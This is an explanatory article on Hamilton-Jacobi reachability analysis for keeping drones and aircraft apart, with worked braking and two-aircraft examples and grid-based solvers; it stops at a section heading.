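# Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and the safe management of large-scale drone traffic

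## The problem of keeping many drones apart, and the terms used

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a control engineering method for calculating, before a vehicle moves, the situations from which it can still avoid danger despite any wind or behavior by another vehicle within stated limits. It also provides the steering that keeps the vehicle out of danger. The tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) lists among the method's advantages that it works with general nonlinear equations of motion and treats bounded disturbances formally. Its main difficulty is that the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables describing the system. This difficulty is most severe in one proposed use, managing the traffic of small unmanned aircraft (drones) over cities, where companies hope to fly hundreds or thousands at once.

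The practical problem is to show in advance that an aircraft flying itself will not hit anything, and that several hundred of them sharing a city's airspace will not hit each other. Most of the terms used to describe this problem already apply to a single drone.

### One drone and a wall

Take a drone flying straight at a wall. Two numbers describe it at any instant, its distance from the wall and its speed towards the wall, and together they make up its *state*. (A real drone needs more: position in three dimensions, heading, tilt and so on.) The *dynamics* are the equations for how the state changes. Here the distance shrinks at the rate of the speed, and the speed changes under two accelerations. One is the *control*, the input that the drone chooses, say up to 4 metres per second squared of braking. The other is the *disturbance*, the input that it does not choose, say gusts that push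 it by up to 1 metre per second squared either way. With $x$ for the distance and $v$ for the speed,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = -u + d, \qquad |u| \le 4,\ |d| \le 1.$$

The *failure set* holds the states that are bad in themselves, here $x \le 0$, the drone touching the wall.

Suppose the drone is flying towards the wall at 12 metres per second. In calm air, full braking stops it in $12^2/(2 \times 4) = 18$ metres. If the wind pushes it towards the wall at full strength throughout, the net braking is only 3 metres per second squared and the drone needs 24 metres. A drone 23 metres from the wall would probably stop in time, but its state is unsafe because the strongest allowed wind would drive it into the wall even under full braking. The *safe set* contains every state from which some control avoids the failure set against every allowed disturbance. For a drone moving towards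 this wall, it is the set of states with $x > v^2/6$. *What is Safety Analysis for Autonomous Systems?*, an introduction for lay readers, illustrates the same idea with a driver who rounds a corner, sees a deer and may already be "doomed to crash".

The size of the safe set depends on how much wind the engineer allows for. Doubling the gust limit to 2 metres per second squared increases the stopping distance at 12 metres per second from 24 metres to 36. A drone therefore needs more airspace when the engineer allows for stronger gusts, which hardly matters for one drone and a wall but matters a good deal in traffic.

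The unsafe states make up the *backward reachable tube* of the failure set, which contains every state from which the disturbance can force the vehicle into failure at some moment within a given time. Strictly, a backward reachable *set* contains the states that lead to failure at exactly the given time. The distinction matters for collisions because an aircraft can enter another's protected space and leave before the time ends, so checking only the final moment would miss the violation. Usage varies, however, and *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) calls the tube a "set". For planning problems, which add a goal, engineers compute a *reach-avoid set*, the states from which a vehicle can reach the goal without entering a forbidden region on the way.

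The wall example can be solved with a one-line formula from school mechanics. Most vehicles have no such formula, so Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the boundary of the safe set by solving a partial differential equation.

### Why simulation does not settle the matter

Engineers could instead simulate the drone flying at the wall many times, under different winds, and count the crashes. Mitchell and colleagues object that a simulation checks one trajectory at a time, and a system with many states or input signals has far too many trajectories to check. Even in the wall example, if the gust can take one of three values (full push, nothing, full pull) every tenth of a second for four seconds, there are $3^{40}$ possible wind histories, about 12 billion billion, from a single starting state.

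Random sampling tends to miss the gust sequences that cause a crash. Suppose a drone 23 metres from the wall brakes fully from 12 metres per second, and each gust is drawn independently with equal odds of a push or a pull. The gusts mostly cancel, the stopping distance stays near 18 metres, and a million simulated flights would very probably all end short of the wall. But a steady push of 1 metre per second squared, which the rules allow, drives the drone into the wall at about 2.4 metres per second. A tester who tried a steady push would find this crash on the first run, and with one drone and one wall that is easy to think of. The worst sequence of inputs is much less obvious when two aircraft are turning around each other, so whether a simulation includes it depends on the tester's imagination.

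A guarantee, by contrast, covers every disturbance history within the limits and every moment up to the time horizon. Whatever the wind does, the control responds as it happens and keeps the vehicle out of the failure set. The calculation does not have to enumerate the 12 billion billion histories, or the continuum of histories in between, because it works with the worst one at each state. The guarantee does not cover a gust of 1.5 metres per second squared, a failed motor or a wall missing from the map. In this literature, "guaranteed safe" always means safe if the model of the vehicle is right and the disturbance stays within its bounds.

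The disturbance can represent other agents as well as weather. Chen (2019), in the university lecture *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis I*, uses it this way and assumes that those agents act in the worst possible way. Tomlin, Pappas and Sastry took the same approach to airliners in the late 1990s, in *Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Management*. They centred the coordinates on one aircraft, so three numbers describe a pair flying at the same altitude: the second aircraft's relative position, forwards and sideways, and its relative heading. The first aircraft's speed or turn rate is the control, and the second's is the disturbance. Each aircraft has a protected zone 2.5 nautical miles in radius, and a conflict begins when the two zones overlap, so the failure set is a cylinder five nautical miles in radius around the first aircraft. Mitchell and colleagues observe that the unsafe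 region extends many miles ahead of the first aircraft but hardly at all behind it, because aircraft only fly forwards.

Treating the other pilot as an enemy is pessimistic, since real pilots do not try to collide. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment of disturbances in general is pessimistic too. Their formulation even lets an uncertain but constant quantity, such as a vehicle's mass, change from moment to moment if that makes the outcome worse. An approximation is *conservative* if its only errors are to call safe states unsafe. Engineers usually accept such errors because calling an unsafe state safe can lead to a collision.

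### Drone traffic and its management

Air traffic controllers keep airliners apart by radar and radio. Drones would mostly fly much lower, at about 200 to 500 feet according to Tomlin's *Low Altitude Flight Management*. *Unmanned aircraft system traffic management* (UTM) is the set of rules and automated services meant to keep drones apart in low airspace where controllers do not provide that service. NASA did the original research in the United States, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) now oversees its implementation. Operators exchange flight plans and positions through a network of computer services, with little or no voice communication with controllers. The main purpose of UTM is to allow flights beyond the operator's sight. It relies on automation because complete human control is impractical at the expected scale and density, according to Sacharny (2022) in *A lane-based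 approach to large-scale unmanned aircraft systems traffic management*.

Drones can be kept apart by planning before flight or by action during it. *Strategic deconfliction* removes conflicts between flight plans before takeoff. If two plans put two drones over the same street corner at the same minute, one of them gets a later departure or another route. Sacharny's description also includes organising the airspace and balancing demand against capacity. *Tactical deconfliction* deals with conflicts that arise in the air after a gust or a late departure has made the plans wrong. One system for this is ACAS sXu, which helps small drones avoid collisions and grew out of long collaboration between the FAA and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL). Reachability could help with both kinds of deconfliction. It can be used to calculate how much space and time to reserve for a drone that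 the wind may push off its path, and the last moment at which a drone in flight must turn.

Package delivery alone would put thousands of drones in the air at once over a city of 2 million people, according to a rough estimate by Chen, Hu and colleagues (2016) in *Reachability-Based Safety and Goal Satisfaction of Unmanned Aerial Platoons on Air Highways*. The estimate assumes that each person orders one drone delivery every two months and that each delivery takes a 30-minute trip.

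Chen and colleagues' own figures imply fewer than "thousands" of drones aloft on average. Two million orders in 60 days is about 33,000 a day, or roughly 16,700 drone-hours at half an hour each. That averages about 700 drones aloft over 24 hours, or about 1,400 if deliveries run only 12 hours a day. Reaching 2,000 would take an hour with about 12% of the day's orders, which is plausible, since spreading orders evenly over 12 hours already puts 8% in each. The averages would also double if the 30 minutes covered only the outward flight and the return took as long. So "thousands" works as a peak, or as the average for heavier use than the paper assumes, but it does not follow from the three numbers given, and the order rate is itself an assumption.

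The correction makes almost no difference to the computation, because computing a joint safe set for all of a city's drones is impractical with either 700 or 3,000 of them. Seven hundred drones form about 245,000 pairs, and describing each drone by only its horizontal position and heading takes 2,100 state variables in total. Mitchell and colleagues reported in 2005 that problems with one to three state variables ran interactively and that four or five were slow but feasible. The computation grows exponentially with the number of variables, and computers have improved far too little since then to make up the difference.

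The number matters more for the choice of traffic rules. Chen and colleagues accept that where aircraft are far apart, each can choose its own route and avoid others one at a time. This works as long as three or more never get into the same conflict, but nobody can predict whether they will, and such a conflict may have no guaranteed way out. They therefore propose a more orderly airspace for busy regions, which makes each flight somewhat less efficient, but they don't specify the density at which it becomes necessary. A two- or threefold difference in demand could determine whether it is needed.

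### Where the method comes from

The mathematics began with the study of pursuit at the RAND Corporation in the early 1950s, where Rufus Isaacs developed the theory of *differential games*, in which two opponents steer a moving system against each other. Breitner's *The Genesis of Differential Games in Light of Isaacs' Contributions* traces Isaacs's book on the subject to four internal memoranda of 1954 and 1955. The numerical methods came from Stanley Osher and James Sethian, who devised level-set methods in the 1980s to follow moving surfaces on a grid. Mitchell and Tomlin (2002) built their software on these methods in *Overapproximating Reachable Sets by Hamilton-Jacobi Projections*. By then Tomlin and colleagues had applied differential games to aircraft conflicts, with NASA funding. Work on drones followed at Berkeley, where Tomlin's group collaborated with NASA's Ames and Armstrong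 centres on the design of low-altitude airspace and proposed air highways, which are virtual pathways for large numbers of drones. For the last stretch of a journey, Tomlin suggests that one possible solution is to reserve space and time for each drone by priority. Mo Chen and Claire Tomlin reviewed this research in *Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability* (2018).

### Kinds of evidence

The claims made for these methods rest on very different kinds of support, and a scheme for drone traffic may have plenty of one kind and none of another. Mathematical proof covers the most cases. Mitchell and colleagues prove that the exact solution of their equation identifies exactly the states from which the opponent can force a collision within the given time. The theorem holds for every case that meets its assumptions, but no proof can establish whether a particular drone in a particular wind meets them.

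The exact solution is rarely available, so a computer approximates it on a grid. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the error of their scheme may have either sign, so the computed unsafe region can be slightly too small, which would label some unsafe states as safe. They checked the code on a two-vehicle problem with a known answer, using about 240,000 points on the true boundary. The average error was under 3% of a grid cell, and the largest was about one cell. This is strong evidence that the code is accurate on that problem, and it gives some reason for confidence on similar ones.

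They also ran the computed sets on about 1,600 cases from recorded traffic handled by the air traffic control centre at Oakland, California. By their account, the method detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. This tested the method against the behaviour of real aircraft and controllers, which a proof cannot do. But the summary does not give the number of conflicts among the 1,600 cases, and detecting all of them would be much weaker evidence if there were only a few.

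A statistical test can show that nearly every starting state is probably safe, but not that every one is. If 3,000 randomly drawn starting states all turn out safe, one can say with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a thousand states drawn in the same way would fail. This is useful when the computation is too large to check any other way. However, the result depends entirely on how the states are drawn, and a failure rate of one in a thousand is high for traffic. At 33,000 deliveries a day, one failure per thousand flights would mean 33 failures daily.

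Flight experiments test whether the aircraft moves as the model predicts and whether the disturbance stays within its bounds, both of which the mathematics has to assume. They are expensive, so they tend to cover a few aircraft under a few conditions, and a short series of flights without a crash is weak evidence about rare events. Traffic simulations can put hundreds of drones over a city and measure the delays and crowding that follow from a rule. But the modeller invents the drones, the wind and the customers, and the objection to sampling applies fully to simulations.

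Operating practice, meaning the record of services that already manage real flights, shows that people and equipment can follow a procedure day after day, even when something breaks. But when few drones are flying, most would miss each other without any management, so a clean record in light traffic is little evidence of how well the same procedure would work with 700 drones in the air.

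## Safety as a game against the worst case

The guarantee in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability comes from a theorem that Mitchell and colleagues proved in 2005 about a game. One player steers the vehicle and tries to keep it out of the failure set, while an imaginary opponent picks the disturbance and tries to force it in.

### Turning safety into a number

In the wall example, $x$ was the distance to the wall. For the general method, let $z$ stand for the whole state, with dynamics

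$$\frac{dz}{dt} = f(z,u,d),$$

where $u$ is the control and $d$ the disturbance. The engineer describes the failure set by a function $l(z)$ that is zero or negative inside the set and positive outside it. The usual choice is the *signed distance*, the distance to the edge of the failure set, counted as negative inside. For the wall this is just $l = x$. For two aircraft that must stay a distance $r$ apart, it is their separation minus $r$.

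Every flight now has a score, the smallest value that $l$ takes along the way. A flight that touches the failure set for an instant scores zero or less, whatever happens afterwards. The tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* describes this kind of step as replacing a "game of kind", which a player simply wins or loses, with a "game of degree", which also has a margin. The player at the controls wants the highest possible score and the opponent wants the lowest. The *value function* is the score when both play perfectly:

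$$V(t,z) = \inf_{\gamma}\ \sup_{u(\cdot)}\ \min_{t \le s \le 0}\ l(\zeta(s)).$$

Here $\zeta(s)$ is the state at time $s$ on a flight that starts from $z$ at time $t$. The clock runs from a negative $t$ up to 0, so a flight with $t=-4$ has a horizon of four seconds. The symbol $\gamma$ is the opponent's strategy, a rule for choosing the disturbance in response to the control. (Inf and sup are the minimum and maximum, allowing for cases where no single choice attains them.)

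*Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) describes $V$ as the worst-case margin of safety. If $l$ is in metres, $V = 3$ means the pilot can keep the vehicle at least 3 metres from the failure set whatever the opponent does, and $V = -2$ means the opponent can force it 2 metres inside. The states with $V \le 0$ form the unsafe set.

### Deriving the equation

Nobody can compute $V$ by trying every strategy, so the derivation uses *dynamic programming*, which solves a long problem by cutting off a short first piece. Let the first piece last $\delta$ seconds. The lowest $l$ over the whole flight is the lower of two numbers: the lowest $l$ during the first $\delta$ seconds, and the lowest $l$ after that. Once the first piece is over, the players face the same game from a new state with less time left, and $V$ at the new state already gives its outcome. Therefore

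$$V(t,z) = \inf_{\gamma}\ \sup_{u(\cdot)}\ \min\Big\{ \min_{t\le s\le t+\delta} l(\zeta(s)),\ \ V\big(t+\delta,\ \zeta(t+\delta)\big)\Big\}.$$

When $\delta$ is very small, $l$ hardly moves from $l(z)$, and the new state is about $z + \delta f$. To first order,

$$V(t+\delta,\ z+\delta f) \approx V(t,z) + \delta\,\big(D_tV + \nabla V\cdot f\big),$$

where $D_tV$ is the rate at which $V$ changes with the clock if the state stays put, and $\nabla V$ (the gradient) lists the slopes of $V$ in each state variable. Putting this into the previous line and subtracting $V(t,z)$ from both sides leaves zero on the left and, on the right, the smaller of $l - V$ and $\delta$ times a rate. Dividing the second term by $\delta$ does not change whether the smaller one is zero, so

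$$\min\big\{\, D_tV + H(z,\nabla V),\ \ l(z) - V \,\big\} = 0, \qquad V(0,z) = l(z),$$

$$H(z,p) = \max_{u}\ \min_{d}\ \ p\cdot f(z,u,d).$$

The *Hamiltonian* $H$ is the rate at which the vehicle's motion changes $V$ when the pilot picks the best control at that moment and the opponent picks the worst disturbance. Computing it requires only one choice of $u$ and $d$ at each state, which is far easier than searching over whole histories of controls and disturbances.

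For the minimum to be zero, neither term can be negative and at least one must be zero. The second term, $l - V$, cannot be negative because $V$ is the worst margin over the whole flight, including the present moment. If the worst moment still lies ahead, $V$ is smaller than $l$ and the first term must be zero. The guaranteed margin then stays constant along the flight, since $V$ already accounts for perfect play on both sides. If the worst moment is now, $V$ equals $l$ and the first term only has to be zero or more. With no time left, the only margin is the present one, so $V(0,z)=l(z)$. The computation starts from this condition and works backwards in time.

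*Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints* (Fisac, Chen and colleagues, 2014) proves a more general result for a game in which an attacker steers towards a target and a defender tries to stop it. The equation above is the special case in which the disturbance is the attacker and the paper's extra constraints are dropped.

### The braking drone, worked in full

Give the drone facing a wall stronger brakes, up to 5 metres per second squared, and gusts of up to 1. Let $v$ now be the rate of change of the distance $x$, so that $v$ is negative when the drone approaches the wall:

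$$\frac{dx}{dt} = v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = u + d, \qquad |u|\le 5,\quad |d|\le 1, \qquad l = x.$$

The wind can cancel at most 1 of the 5 units of braking, so the pilot can count on 4. If the horizon is long enough for the drone to stop,

$$V(x,v) = x - \frac{v^2}{2(5-1)} \ \text{ for } v<0, \qquad V(x,v) = x \ \text{ for } v\ge 0.$$

At 10 metres per second towards the wall, $V$ is zero at 12.5 metres from the wall, so the drone must start braking by that point. Without the disturbance it could wait until 10 metres, so the guarantee against wind requires an extra 2.5 metres.

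To check the formula, start with a drone approaching the wall. The slope of $V$ is 1 in $x$ and $-v/4$ in $v$, and the second slope is positive because $v$ is negative. The best control is therefore $u=+5$, the worst disturbance is $d=-1$, and

$$H = 1\cdot v + \left(-\frac{v}{4}\right)(5-1) = v - v = 0.$$

$V$ does not depend on time here, so $D_tV$ and the first term of the equation are both zero. The second term, $l - V = v^2/8$, is positive, so the smaller of the two is zero, as required. For a hovering or retreating drone, $V = x = l$, so the second term is zero. The slopes of $V$ are 1 and 0, which gives $H = v \ge 0$, and the equation holds again.

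A short horizon may end before the drone can stop. Let $\tau = -t$ be the seconds remaining. If $|v| > 4\tau$, the formula becomes $V = x + v\tau + 2\tau^2$, for which $D_tV = -(v+4\tau)$ and $H = v + 4\tau$, and these cancel. At 10 metres per second, the unsafe distance is 8 metres for a one-second horizon, 12 metres for two seconds, and 12.5 metres for two and a half seconds or longer. At that speed, a drone 9 metres from the wall is safe for one second but will hit the wall soon after, even at full braking, so a guarantee over a short horizon can hold without showing that the drone can avoid a collision.

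*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) notes that $V$ settles in this way for many systems as the horizon grows. Engineers who want safety at all times use the settled $V$, as *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) does throughout.

The value function also determines the best control at any state, which is the one that attains the maximum in $H$. Here that means full braking whenever the slope of $V$ in $v$ is positive. The drone does not need this control until $V$ gets close to zero, so safety filters leave its planned control unchanged until then.

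### Kinks and the viscosity solution

The braking drone's $V$ has a gradient everywhere, but many value functions do not. Mitchell (2004) gives a simple example, which he calls the ice-cream cone, in *Demonstrating Numerical Convergence to the Analytic Solution of some Backwards Reachable Sets*. A vehicle drifts towards a round obstacle of radius $r$ at speed $\gamma$ and can dodge sideways at speed $\alpha$. The unsafe set is the disc plus a pointed cone on the side the vehicle comes from, with its tip at a distance $r\sqrt{\alpha^2+\gamma^2}/\alpha$ from the centre (about $1.41r$ if the two speeds are equal). A vehicle on the centre line can dodge left or right with the same result. $V$ has a crease along that line and no gradient there, so the equation as written has no meaning on the line.

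Requiring the equation to hold only where the slopes exist is too weak a fix, because it lets in false solutions. Suppose that a drone drifts along a line at up to 1 metre per second either way, with no obstacle anywhere, and that $l = 1$ at every point. The true value function is $V = 1$. Another function equals 1 where the position $y$ satisfies $|y| \ge \tau$ and $1-\tau+|y|$ elsewhere. It also starts from the right values at $\tau=0$ and satisfies the equation wherever it has a slope. Yet for any horizon of a second or more, it marks the point $y=0$ as unsafe, even though there is nothing to hit.

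The definition of a *viscosity solution* excludes such functions by a test at the creases. Margellos and Lygeros (2009) state this test for a closely related equation in *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games*. If a smooth function touches $V$ at one point and lies above it nearby, substituting the smooth function's slopes at that point into the left-hand side of the equation must give zero or more. If the smooth function touches $V$ from below, the result must be zero or less. The false solution above has a V-shaped valley at $y=0$. The flat function $1-\tau$ touches it there from below, and its slopes give a positive number, so the false solution fails the test.

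Under the stated assumptions, the equation has exactly one viscosity solution, which is the value of the game, $V$. Fisac and colleagues prove by contradiction that $V$ is a solution. If $V$ failed the test at some point, one player could gain a little over a short time, and $V$ would violate the dynamic programming rule from which the equation came.

### Why the opponent moves second

The order of max and min in the Hamiltonian specifies what the opponent knows when choosing the disturbance. The minimum over $d$ is on the inside, so the opponent sees the pilot's current input first. Formally, the opponent uses a *non-anticipative strategy*, which means that if two control histories are identical up to some moment, the opponent must respond identically up to that moment. The opponent therefore knows the pilot's past and present inputs but not future ones.

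Mitchell and colleagues chose the non-anticipative pattern after considering three others. In the open-loop pattern, both players fix all their inputs in advance, which does not describe a vehicle whose controller reacts to what happens. The second pattern lets the opponent know the pilot's future inputs, which is unrealistic for a disturbance. The third, state feedback, lets both players see only the current state. It would match real controllers best, but it is hard to turn into a differential equation. The researchers accepted the non-anticipative pattern because its value is never higher than the value under state feedback, so the unsafe set can be too large but not too small.

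Wind does not respond to a drone's control signals. The tutorial justifies modeling it as if it did on the grounds that, whatever control the pilot chooses, one of the possible disturbances will be the worst for that control, and a guarantee has to cover it.

Mitchell shows that the order of play makes no difference when control and disturbance enter the dynamics as separate added terms, as they do in many problems. In the braking example, the wind can add up to 1 metre per second squared whatever the brakes do, so seeing the command first does not help. Seeing it first would help if the disturbance were a steering fault that can reverse commands, so that the vehicle moves at the rate $u\,d$, where $u$ and $d$ are each $+1$ or $-1$. An opponent who sees the command can always send the vehicle the wrong way, but if the pilot could see the fault first, the pilot would always send it the right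 way. For problems of this sort, notes by Carnegie Mellon University's Intent Lab describe the resulting unsafe set as slightly more conservative.

### Sets and tubes, backward and forward, avoiding and reaching

The score in the value function is the lowest $l$ at any time, so $V \le 0$ marks a backward reachable *tube*. Scoring a flight only by its final $l$ gives the simpler equation $D_tV + H = 0$ and a backward reachable *set*, which can leave out states that lead to a collision. Suppose the braking drone starts 10 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second, with a horizon of four seconds and the wind pushing throughout. Under full braking it passes through the wall's position, goes 2.5 metres beyond, reverses, and at four seconds is 2 metres in front of the wall again. The final-time calculation classifies this starting state as safe because it marks only distances up to 8 metres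 as unsafe, while the tube correctly marks everything up to 12.5 metres.

Mitchell and colleagues closed this loophole with an extra input for the opponent, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the dynamics. Setting it to 0 freezes the vehicle, so an opponent who has forced it into the failure set can hold it there until the clock runs out. Freezing adds no new states to the path, and therefore gives the opponent no reach that the real disturbance lacks. In the equation, the opponent freezes the motion whenever $H$ is positive, and this turns $H$ into the smaller of 0 and $H$:

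$$D_tV + \min\{0,\ H(z,\nabla V)\} = 0.$$

This is the equation in their 2005 theorem. When the failure set and dynamics do not change with time, it gives the same tube as the version with $l - V$. Fisac and colleagues' version also handles moving obstacles and goals, which matters when planning drones' paths one after another.

All of these sets are computed backward from a target. A *forward* reachable set starts from the vehicle's current state and contains the states it could reach. If brakes, throttle and wind can all take any allowed value, a drone 15 metres from a wall and approaching at 10 metres per second could be anywhere from 7 metres in front of the wall to 17 metres past it after two seconds. The drone is safe because the pilot would brake, but the range still includes the wall. Forward sets are therefore useful for estimating how much airspace a drone might occupy, while a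 backward tube is better suited to deciding whether the drone can still avoid something.

Exchanging the two players' aims turns avoiding into reaching. Let $l \le 0$ now describe a goal. The pilot wants the smallest $l$ and the disturbance opposes this, so the Hamiltonian becomes

$$H(z,p) = \min_{u}\ \max_{d}\ \ p\cdot f(z,u,d),$$

and $V \le 0$ marks the states from which the pilot can reach the goal within the horizon against any allowed disturbance. The disturbance stays on the inside and keeps its advantage. Replace the wall with a finish line at $x = 0$ and start the drone at rest. It can count on 4 metres per second squared towards the line even in a headwind, which covers 8 metres in two seconds, so the set contains every starting distance up to 8 metres. A drone at rest in front of a wall, by contrast, is safe at any positive distance. A reach-avoid set combines the two aims, and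 Fisac and colleagues compute it by adding a second function for the forbidden region.

### Two aircraft

When the opponent is another aircraft, Mitchell and colleagues give each of the two a fixed speed and a limited turn rate. They use the same three relative coordinates as Tomlin, Pappas and Sastry: $x$ forwards from the first aircraft, $y$ to its left, and $\theta$ for the relative heading of the second. With speeds $v_a$ and $v_b$ and turn rates $a$ and $b$ (positive to the left),

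$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -v_a + v_b\cos\theta + a\,y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = v_b\sin\theta - a\,x, \qquad \frac{d\theta}{dt} = b - a.$$

The term $-v_a$ appears because the first aircraft flies forwards and everything else falls back relative to it. The terms with $v_b$ describe the second aircraft's own motion. When the first aircraft turns left, its coordinates turn with it and everything else appears to swing right, which gives the terms $a\,y$ and $-a\,x$. The first aircraft chooses $a$ between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, and its opponent chooses $b$ between $-\beta$ and $\beta$. The aircraft collide if they are less than $r$ apart, whatever their relative heading, so $l = \sqrt{x^2+y^2} - r$.

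Write $p_x$, $p_y$ and $p_\theta$ for the slopes of $V$. Multiplying them by the three rates and collecting the terms that contain each turn rate gives

$$H = -p_x v_a + p_x v_b\cos\theta + p_y v_b\sin\theta + \max_a\, a\,\sigma + \min_b\, b\,p_\theta, \qquad \sigma = p_x y - p_y x - p_\theta.$$

The first aircraft's turn rate appears only in the product $a\,\sigma$. This product is largest at one end of the turn rate's allowed range, so the best command is a full left turn when $\sigma$ is positive and a full right turn when $\sigma$ is negative. Control engineers call this a *bang-bang* command because it jumps between extremes. The worst-case opponent turns fully right when $p_\theta$ is positive and fully left when it is negative.

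Near a collision, the sign of $\sigma$ gives the turn one would expect. Differentiating $\sigma$ along a flight in which both sides play perfectly gives $d\sigma/dt = v_a p_y$. At the closest approach $V$ equals $l$, so $\sigma$ is zero and $p_y$ has the same sign as $y$. If the other aircraft is on the left, $\sigma$ was therefore rising towards zero and was negative just before, so the command is a full right turn, away from the intruder. The same calculation for $p_\theta$ shows that the opponent turns towards the first aircraft. Neither rule is certain to hold earlier in the encounter, because the slopes change as the aircraft turn, so the computer has to get the sign from $V$ itself.

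In Mitchell's test case, both aircraft fly at speed 5 with turn rates up to 1, in arbitrary units, and they count as colliding if they come within a distance of 5. The unsafe tube stops growing after about 2.6 time units, so extra time beyond that does not help the pursuer. An aircraft can turn through roughly 150 degrees in 2.6 time units.

For recorded airline traffic, Mitchell and colleagues play the game twice for each pair of aircraft, treating each in turn as the threat. In one conflict, between a flight arriving at San Francisco from Philadelphia and another flying from Anchorage to Los Angeles, the controller resolved the problem by sending the first aircraft down to 24,000 feet. A game with only level turns does not include that escape. Omitting an aircraft's own options in this way can only make the unsafe set larger, but omitting the other aircraft's options is more dangerous,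 because an intruder that climbs or accelerates may cause a collision from a state classified as safe.

### What the theorem assumes

Mitchell and colleagues assume that the control and the disturbance each come from a closed and bounded range. The dynamics $f$ must be bounded, continuous and *Lipschitz* in the state, which means there is a limit on how steeply they vary with it. Each starting state and pair of input histories then leads to exactly one trajectory. The failure set must be closed, and the function $l$ that describes it must be bounded and Lipschitz.

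The braking drone technically violates two of these conditions, because neither its speed nor its distance from the wall has an upper limit, but this matters little. For the distance, capping $l$ at 100 metres leaves the unsafe set unchanged. For the speed, *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) replaces boundedness with the weaker condition that $f$ grows at most in proportion to the size of the state, which the drone satisfies.

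The practical assumptions are harder to satisfy. One is that the model of the drone's dynamics is accurate. Suppose a heavy parcel reduces the drone's braking from 5 to 4 metres per second squared without the engineer's knowledge. The drone still starts braking 12.5 metres from the wall, and in the worst wind it hits the wall at 5 metres per second. A delay of 0.2 seconds before the brakes take hold would use up another 2 metres. The two-aircraft game lets the turn rate jump from full left to full right, but a real aircraft has to roll first. Mitchell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that their simple model predicts high-altitude airline traffic well enough, but that evidence does not apply to a small drone between buildings.

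The disturbance must also stay within its bounds. A steady gust of 2 instead of 1 raises the stopping distance from 12.5 to 16.7 metres, exactly as the weakened brakes do, because only the net deceleration matters. If the disturbance exceeds its bounds, the theorem no longer rules out a crash, although the drone may still avoid one because it is far from the edge of the safe set or the gust is brief. The engineer can also treat errors in the model as part of the disturbance, which makes the unsafe set larger.

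The third requirement is that the controller knows the state. *An Improved Level Set Method for Reachability Problems in Differential Games* (2021) explicitly assumes a "fully observable state". Real drones estimate their position and speed from imperfect sensors. If a drone is 12 metres from the wall when it measures 12.5, it brakes too late and can hit the wall at 2 metres per second. An error in speed matters more, because a drone flying at 10.5 metres per second needs 13.8 metres to stop but will allow only 12.5 if it measures its speed as 10. If neither error can exceed half a metre or half a metre per second, braking at 14.3 metres covers both. This correction works because the drone only has to brake and keep braking, whereas a controller that must choose between left and right needs a good estimate throughout.

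Finally, the theorem applies to the exact solution of the equation. A computed boundary that is half a metre too close to the wall has the same effect as misreading the distance by half a metre. The braking drone problem can be solved analytically, but Liao and Liang (2022) write in *Computation of Reachable Sets Based on Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equation with Running Cost Function* that finding reachable sets this way is nearly impossible except in special problems.

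## Computing the safe set on a grid, and ways to shrink the problem

Formulas for $V$ are rare, so engineers usually lay a grid over the possible states and compute a value of $V$ at each grid point. They start from $V = l$, which holds when no time is left, and work backwards in time in small steps.

### Marching backwards

The equation from the previous section gives the rule for one step. If the solver has $V$ for some horizon and wants it for a horizon longer by $\Delta$ seconds, it computes

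$$V_{\text{new}}(z) = \min\big\{\, l(z),\ \ V(z) + \Delta\, H(z, \nabla V) \,\big\}.$$

The slopes in $\nabla V$ come from differences between neighbouring grid points, and the choice of neighbour matters. Suppose that a vehicle with no controls drifts at 1 metre per second towards a cable 0.6 metres thick. With $x$ for the distance to the cable's centre, $l(x) = |x| - 0.3$. The grid points are 1 metre apart and each step lasts half a second. A vehicle at $x=2$ is heading for $x=1$, so the solver should use the slope between those two points. The value at $x=3$, behind the vehicle, contains no information about what lies ahead. Taking the slope from the side the vehicle is moving towards is the *upwind* method, and here it reduces the rule to

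$$V_{\text{new}}(x) = \min\big\{\, l(x),\ \ \tfrac12\,[V(x) + V(x-1)] \,\big\}.$$

The value at $x=2$ starts at 1.7 and falls to 1.2, 0.7, 0.325 and 0.075 over the first four steps.

The steps must be short enough that the vehicle crosses no more than one cell in each. With steps of three seconds, the same method gives $-1.3$ at $x=2$ after one step and $-4.3$ after two. These values are impossible, since $l$ is never below $-0.3$ anywhere. With several state variables the limit is

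$$\Delta \left( \frac{\alpha_1}{h_1} + \dots + \frac{\alpha_n}{h_n} \right) \le 1,$$

where $h_i$ is the grid spacing in variable $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is the fastest rate at which that variable can change. Take the braking drone with speeds up to 12 metres per second, brakes of 5 and gusts of 1 metre per second squared, and a spacing of 0.25 in both variables. The limit is 1/72 of a second, so a four-second horizon takes 288 steps. Halving the spacing doubles the number of steps and quadruples the number of points, which makes eight times the work.

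In most problems the direction of motion depends on the control, which in turn depends on the slopes, so the solver cannot tell in advance which side is upwind. The *Lax-Friedrichs* method avoids the question by using both sides. It puts the average of the two slopes into $H$ and adds a correction:

$$\hat H = H\!\left(z,\ \frac{p^- + p^+}{2}\right) + \sum_i \alpha_i\, \frac{p_i^+ - p_i^-}{2}.$$

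Here $p_i^-$ and $p_i^+$ are the slopes towards the lower and higher neighbour in variable $i$. The correction, called *dissipation*, smooths $V$ slightly and keeps the computation stable. For the drifting vehicle, the formula reduces to the upwind method. *LevelSetPy* (2025), a Python package, combines upwind slopes and Lax-Friedrichs Hamiltonians with Runge-Kutta time steps, which average several trial steps to reduce error.

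### Why the computed unsafe set can be too small

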